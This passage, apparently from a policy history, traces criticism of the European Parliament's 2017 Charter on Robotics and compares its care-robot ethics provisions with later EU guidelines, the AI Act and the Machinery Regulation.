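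Corinne Cath, Sandra Wachter and colleagues made a broader criticism in *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'*, which first appeared online in 2017. They compared the Delvaux report with reports from the White House and a committee of the UK House of Commons. They concluded that all three dealt adequately with a range of ethical, social and economic questions, but that none had a political vision or long-term strategy for the kind of society that AI should help to build. This criticism fits the Charter well, since it has detailed advice on switching off a camera while a carer washes a resident but nothing on how much of a country's elderly care robots should do.

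The Parliament also held an online public consultation from February to June 2017. It drew about 300 responses, most from individuals and a few dozen from organisations. Around nine in ten respondents wanted public regulation of robotics and AI, and they considered ethical principles among the most urgent subjects. Because respondents chose to take part, the figures reflect the views of people with a strong interest in the subject, not Europeans in general. Support for regulation also does not imply support for a voluntary code.

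By 2018 the debate had shifted almost entirely to electronic personality. In April, experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics sent the Commission an open letter opposing the idea. The signatories included Nevejans, who had already rejected it in her study. They argued that no existing model of legal personality suits a robot. In their view, a robot cannot have the status of a natural person, because it would then have human rights, or the status of a company, because a company is directed by human beings. They also thought that the proposal overestimated what robots could do and was too influenced by science fiction.

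Agence Europe's *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* reports Delvaux's answer to the letter, which 162 experts had signed by then. She replied that the Parliament had never meant to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to examine the legal questions. The texts mostly support her. Her draft had spoken of electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations", but the adopted version dropped those words, put the idea off to "the long run" and mentioned only the duty to make good any damage. The signatories still had a fair point, since the resolution did ask the Commission to consider the status.

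The letter did not criticize the Charter. One sub-paragraph of the resolution, which Parliament had kept by a margin of 28 votes, drew far more public criticism than the five pages of ethical rules, which hardly anyone had opposed.

### Principles without a profession

The strongest general argument against codes like the Charter appeared in 2019. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Brent Mittelstadt, an Oxford ethicist who had also worked on the comparison with Cath, observed that many AI ethics initiatives had settled on principles close to the four from medical ethics. He doubted that they would work as well outside medicine, for four reasons:

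- Doctors and patients share an aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a duty to put the patient's interests first. Developers usually work for companies with other interests.
- Medicine has a long professional history, which gives doctors a common idea of what good practice is.
- Hospitals have tested ways of turning principles into decisions, such as ethics committees and the review of difficult cases.
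- A doctor who violates professional standards can face a lawsuit or lose the right to practise.

The care robot shows how much the first reason matters. The company sells to the nursing home, which may want to save staff time, but the resident may want companionship or to be left in peace. If an engineer finds that residents drink more when a carer sits down with them, beneficence is a reason to tell the home not to buy the robot. A doctor in a similar position can cite a duty to the patient, whereas the engineer has an employer who needs the sale.

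There are good replies to Mittelstadt's objection, though none defends the whole Charter. Some robots are already subject to the authority of medical institutions. In Lleida, a hospital committee had to approve the trial, and the Charter's code for research ethics committees relies on this kind of power. The objection is therefore much weaker against that code than against the engineers' code or the licences.

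EU product liability rules have made producers pay for damage from defective products since the 1980s, so a company that ignores the principle of non-maleficence and sells a dangerous robot may end up in court. Producers face no comparable sanction for a robot that is safe but useless, or too expensive for most homes, so beneficence and justice depend far more on goodwill.

A third reply is that professions can grow around a code. The American Medical Association adopted its code of ethics in 1847, decades before most American states had effective licensing of doctors. Robotics could develop the same way, but somebody would have to build the institutions. The Charter has no plan for a professional body, a complaints procedure or compulsory training, so Mittelstadt's objection to relying on principles alone still applies.

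### Does reading a code change decisions?

Researchers can test Winfield's hope that a code would make engineers think. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested a different code in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a large professional society for computer scientists. The researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short stories, each ending in an ethical decision. They told one group to consider the ACM's code when deciding and gave a control group no such instruction.

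The code made no observable difference to the answers. This is discouraging for the Charter, because the code was more likely to influence people in the experiment than in ordinary work. The participants had just been told to use it, had no deadline, and gave up nothing by making the ethical choice.

The study could still have missed a small effect. Suppose the 168 participants had formed two groups of 84, and half of the control group had made the more ethical choice in some yes-or-no story. By the usual statistical standards, the code would have had to raise that share to about 72% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. An increase to 55% would probably have gone unnoticed, though it might matter across thousands of engineers. Combining the answers to several stories somewhat improves the chance of detecting an effect.

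The experiment also tested only one way a code can work, through a single brief reading in an online study. It could not measure the effect of a university teaching a code for a whole term, a funding body making it a condition of a grant, or an engineer showing it to a manager when refusing to ship a product. The participants were also answering questions about imaginary cases, and people may behave differently when they have something to gain.

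In a 2008 experiment, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely found that students who tried to recall the Ten Commandments did not cheat afterwards on a paid test. When Bruno Verschuere and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 laboratories in 2018, the reminder did not reduce cheating. Recalling a religious text is not the same as reading a professional code, but the result does not support the idea that a moral reminder is enough to change behaviour.

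Later work suggests that ignorance of ethics may not be the main obstacle. *It's about power* (2023), by David Gray Widder and colleagues, draws on a survey of 115 software practitioners and interviews with 21 of them about ethical concerns at work. Many had recognised a problem without the help of a code of conduct. What they could do about it depended on whether they could afford to lose the job, whether their visa was tied to the employer, and whether a manager would listen. An engineer at the care-robot company who wanted to delay a launch would face the same difficulties. The Charter tells engineers to disclose dangers promptly but offers no protection to those who do.

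## What later EU guidelines and laws took up, 2017–2026

A later text may cite the Charter or its resolution, repeat the Charter's wording, or merely resemble it. Only citations and repeated wording are evidence of influence, and repeated wording is not evidence if both texts copied it from the same source. Resemblance proves little because the Charter's drafters borrowed so much. If a 2024 law requires machines to identify themselves, for example, legislators may have taken the idea from the British principles of 2010 or thought of it independently.

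The resolution covers liability, drones and employment as well as ethics, so an author who cites it has not necessarily read the annex.

### The Commission's answer

The Commission replied formally to the resolution in 2017, in a document that Parltrack lists as SP(2017)310. It never proposed the directive on civil law rules for robots that the Parliament had requested, so it never had to decide how such a law should "take into account" the Charter.

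In the European Parliament debate the day before the vote, Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, agreed that robotics needed an ethical approach and wanted to base it on the values in the EU treaty and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. The resolution relies on both, but also on the four principles from medicine. The Commission's later work mostly started from fundamental rights, and an approach based on those rights alone does not need the Charter on Robotics. Moedas also reminded members that EU laws on machinery, product safety and data protection already applied to robots.

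### The European Group on Ethics

In 2018, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, 15 experts who advise the Commission, cited the Delvaux report in its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems*. The statement notes that the Parliament had called for "a guiding ethical framework" for robots, but doesn't mention that the Parliament had already written one. It describes the Asilomar AI Principles more fully, including who signed them. Those 23 principles came out of a conference held by the American non-profit Future of Life Institute.

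The group mainly called for an international framework "for the design, production, use and governance" of AI and robotics. In paragraph 11 of its resolution, the European Parliament had asked for one covering "the development, design, production, use and modification of robots". The group also paraphrased that paragraph, so it probably took the phrase from there. This is evidence that the resolution's main text influenced the group, but not that the Charter did.

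The group proposed nine principles of its own:

- human dignity
- autonomy
- responsibility
- justice, equity and solidarity
- democracy
- rule of law and accountability
- security, safety, and bodily and mental integrity
- data protection and privacy
- sustainability

Autonomy and justice are also in the Charter, and much of the detail is similar. In both, people should know whether they are dealing with a machine, developers should take precautions, and humans keep moral responsibility for what machines do. But the group disagreed with the Parliament's use of "autonomy" for robots as well as people. It thought the word was a misnomer for machines, since only people can choose the rules they live by. It therefore put "autonomous" in quotation marks whenever it applied the word to a system.

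It also suggested considering two new rights. One was a right to meaningful human contact. Nevejans had recommended something similar to JURI in 2016, but the Charter left it out. The other was a right not to be "profiled, measured, analysed, coached or nudged". A robot that records how much residents drink and encourages them to drink more does most of those things, so a care home would at least need to give residents a way to decline.

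The group wanted systems to use and share personal data only with informed consent, the same mistake as in the Charter's licence for users.

### The Commission chooses its sources

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (April 2018) announced that ethics guidelines would follow by the end of the year. They were to build on the work of the European Group on Ethics and "take inspiration from other similar efforts". The Commission cited the 2017 resolution only for its "wide-ranging recommendations on civil law rules on robotics".

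A footnote mentions some of those efforts but not the Charter. It lists the Asilomar principles, a draft declaration from Montreal and ten principles from UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions.

The same footnote lists EU work as well as international work, including the European Group's statement and a planned assessment by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency. The Charter was 14 months old and would have fitted there, so being an EU text does not explain its absence. The Commission knew about the resolution, which it cited elsewhere in the document, but did not name the Charter as a source for its guidelines. This omission is stronger evidence against the Charter's influence than it would be if the Commission had not known about the resolution.

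In 2016, Kaja Kallas tried and failed to write the innovation principle into the Charter. The European Commission later adopted the principle, stating in the 2018 document that it applied it to any new regulatory proposals on AI.

### Where the expert group found its principles

The Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) in June 2018, according to Nathalie Smuha's *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Smuha coordinated the group, which had 52 members from universities, companies and civil society. That December, the group published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), which set out five principles: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability.

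The first four principles have the same names as the Charter's and appear in the same order, but the fifth, "explicability", suggests another source. This unusual word is not in the Charter, but it is in a paper from the AI4People project. The Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi led that project's scientific committee and was also a member of the expert group.

Floridi and colleagues published *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* in late 2018. They collected 47 principles from six documents:

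- the Asilomar AI Principles
- the Montreal declaration
- the general principles in *Ethically Aligned Design*, by the engineers' association IEEE
- the European Group on Ethics' statement
- five principles from a committee of the UK House of Lords
- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, an organisation founded by technology companies

They found that most of the 47 principles fitted under the four principles of medical ethics. The rest concerned how an AI system works and who is responsible for how it works, which they combined in a new principle, explicability.

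The Charter was recent enough for AI4People to have used it as a seventh document, and Floridi knew the Delvaux report because he had worked with Cath on the critique of it. There is an indirect link from the Parliament to the expert group, because the European Group on Ethics cited Delvaux and AI4People used the European Group's statement. But the four principles didn't come from the European Group, which had nine, arranged differently. AI4People took the four from medicine, as the Charter's drafters had done before it, so the similarity between the expert group's draft and the Charter comes more from a shared source than from borrowing.

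### How beneficence disappeared

The draft of the expert group's ethics guidelines drew more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The group presented the final version on 8 April 2019. It has only four principles, quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU High-Level Expert Group on AI calls for transparency & non-discrimination* (2019).

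| Charter, 2017 | Draft guidelines, December 2018 | Final guidelines, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Beneficence | None |
| Non-maleficence | Non-maleficence | Prevention of harm |
| Autonomy | Autonomy of humans | Respect for human autonomy |
| Justice | Justice | Fairness |
| None | Explicability | Explicability |

The final guidelines most likely dropped beneficence because they present their principles as imperatives rooted in fundamental rights. Rights law can oblige any company to avoid harming people or treating them unfairly, but it contains no general duty to do people good. It is also unclear what such a duty would require of the maker of a chess program. Doctors have this duty because they have patients, and Mittelstadt objected that developers have no comparable relationship. The guidelines kept the idea of doing good in a lower-level requirement on "societal and environmental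 well-being".

The change matters for care robots like the one in Lleida. Residents drank less with that robot, which a critic could call a failure of beneficence under the Charter. Under the final guidelines, the critic would have to show that drinking less harmed the residents, which is harder to do if they stay well.

In other respects, the High-Level Expert Group on AI dealt with problems that the Charter had left open. The Charter has no way for an engineer to sign up to it. In its draft guidelines, the group promised a mechanism for organisations to endorse them formally, but in the final version it instead invited organisations to try out a list of assessment questions. The group also warned in the draft that aims such as transparency and privacy can conflict, and told developers to document the trade-offs they make. The Charter mentions a "pre-set hierarchy of values" for such conflicts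 but never supplies one. Documenting trade-offs is less ambitious, but a company can do it. For example, if a thirsty resident sends the robot away, the company would have to write down whether the robot tries again, and why.

The survey *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) names all four parts of the Charter and calls the expert group the most prominent of the EU's initiatives. It presents the two as successive events and does not trace the group to the Charter.

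### The Parliament asks for binding rules

The clearest citations of the 2017 resolution come from the European Parliament itself. *A comprehensive European industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), also a Parliament resolution, cites it at the top and repeats its recital on designing robots to preserve people's dignity, autonomy and self-determination. The citation and the repeated recital each meet the test, but in both cases the Parliament is drawing on its own earlier text.

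On 20 October 2020, the Parliament adopted a resolution on the ethics of AI, robotics and related technologies by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions. The rapporteur was Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish Socialist. This resolution also cites the one from 2017. Its annex contains a complete draft regulation with binding duties on safety, transparency, bias, privacy and the environment, whereas Delvaux's charter was voluntary.

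The draft regulation would have given each member state a supervisory authority, which could issue a "European certificate of ethical compliance" after assessing a high-risk system. This certificate was much closer to a real licence than anything in the Charter. The draft also dropped the Charter's division into engineers, ethics committees, designers and users.

The Commission did not adopt the certificate when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but the final Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, cites the 2020 resolution in a recital on protecting ethical principles. The Charter is therefore two citations away from the EU's main law on AI. Another recital directly cites the expert group's guidelines and summarises their seven requirements.

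### Ethics review of EU-funded research

The nearest successor to the Charter's code for research ethics committees is the ethics review in Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme for 2021 to 2027. Applicants fill in an ethics self-assessment, which includes questions on AI. Independent experts then examine proposals that raise serious issues, and they can attach conditions. Under the programme's rules, the Commission must reject or end a project that is ethically unacceptable.

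Horizon Europe also specifies what a risk assessment should contain and when funding bodies should reject a dangerous project, both of which the Charter left open. The Commission's 2021 guidance for developers, *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence*, covers six principles and then the stages of building a system. A company with an EU grant for a care robot could use it to decide at the design stage what the robot's camera should record, instead of waiting for a committee to object.

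This resemblance does not show that the Charter influenced the guidance, and the influence may have run the other way. The Commission was reviewing the ethics of research proposals long before 2017, and Mihalis Kritikos had worked in its review service before joining the Parliament's foresight unit. Kritikos later returned to the Commission to work on the ethics of AI research. The Charter may therefore have had some influence without being cited, but nothing in the guidance requires that explanation.

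The reviewers' power also depends on the grant. A company that pays for its own trial does not come under Horizon Europe's rules.

### The Charter beside binding law

Two EU regulations now cover much of what the licence for designers recommended. The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI for certain listed uses, such as hiring, and some AI that performs a safety function in a product. The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, covers machine safety in general and replaces an older directive.

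| Charter clause | Binding law | Applies from | Relation to the Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots are identifiable as robots | AI Act, Article 50: people must learn that they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 | Resemblance |
| Obvious kill switches | AI Act, Article 14: a human overseer can bring a high-risk system to a safe halt | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in products | Resemblance |
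| Obvious kill switches | Machinery Regulation: most machines need an emergency stop | 20 January 2027 | Resemblance |
| Decisions can be reconstructed and traced | AI Act, Article 12: high-risk systems log events automatically | As for Article 14 | Resemblance |
| A positive REC opinion before real-world tests | AI Act, Article 60: a public authority approves the test plan | 2 August 2026 | Resemblance |
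| Informed consent before any interaction | AI Act, Article 61: participants in real-world tests give documented consent | 2 August 2026 | Resemblance |
| A voluntary code of conduct | AI Act, Article 95: the EU's AI Office and member states encourage voluntary codes | 2 August 2026 | Resemblance |

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will apply later than the original dates of August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for products. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the Parliament and the Council backed the new dates in 2026. In December 2026, a company must already tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, but the Act's duties on logs and safe halts will not apply for at least another year.

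None of these provisions cites the Charter or shares more than a word or two with it. "Traceability" appears in both the licence for designers and Article 12, but engineers used the term long before either. The Charter also recommended emergency stops, which EU law has required on machines since the first Machinery Directive of 1989, so many robot makers already had to include them.

The binding versions of the Charter's provisions are usually better drafted. For example, the Machinery Regulation says an emergency stop must not create additional risks, which covers a robot that is lifting a patient when someone presses the button. The Charter's kill switch provision has no such condition.

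The duty to identify machines has also become more precise. Article 50 of the AI Act makes an exception where a reasonably observant person would notice that they were dealing with a machine. That alone would be little help to a care home resident who mistakes a robotic seal for a live animal. But a recital adds that providers should consider people who are vulnerable because of age or disability if the system is meant for them. The maker of a care robot would have to consider residents with dementia, and a small label on the back would probably not be enough.

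Article 61 requires consent only from people who take part in a test, which avoids the Charter's least workable rule, that everyone who meets a robot must consent. A delivery driver who passes a robot in a corridor, for example, need not sign anything. The article also provides for a participant's legal representative to receive a copy of the consent, whereas the Charter does not mention representatives.

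The Charter was stricter than the Act on ethics review, which Article 60 leaves to other EU and national laws. Under Article 60, a market surveillance authority, which checks product safety, approves tests. If it does not answer within 30 days, the company can normally go ahead. Reminding people to drink is not one of the high-risk uses the Act lists, so the maker of a robot that only does this might not need even the authority's approval. In a case like Lleida, the hospital's committee would remain the main safeguard.

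Article 60 also includes a limited form of reversibility, requiring that testers be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. A tester can disregard a recommendation on a screen, but cannot reverse a resident's fall after the robot has knocked them over. No EU law requires the reversibility model that the engineers' code describes.

An engineers' code could most easily have returned under Article 95 of the AI Act, which lets companies and their associations write voluntary codes for AI that is not high-risk. The article lists what these codes might cover, including effects on vulnerable people. For ethical content, it refers to the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI, which the expert group wrote. An association of care-robot makers could still copy passages from the Charter, but nothing in the Act directs it to the Charter.

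### What found no successor

Later EU guidelines and laws contain almost no rules for ordinary people like those in the Charter's licence for users. The AI Act gives organisations that use high-risk AI duties such as following the instructions and assigning someone competent to oversee the system. But it exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a person with a care robot in their own home has no duties under it.

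Manufacturers will be responsible for keeping part of the licence's promise that users need not fear psychological harm. The Machinery Regulation requires them to consider the psychological stress that people may feel when they share a space with a machine. For example, if a robot frightens residents by coming up behind them silently, the manufacturer has to address the problem.

The ban on turning a robot into a weapon has no counterpart in the AI Act, which excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. Neither regulation took up the justice principle's call for affordable care robots, so a manufacturer can comply with both and still sell a robot that only the richest nursing homes can afford.
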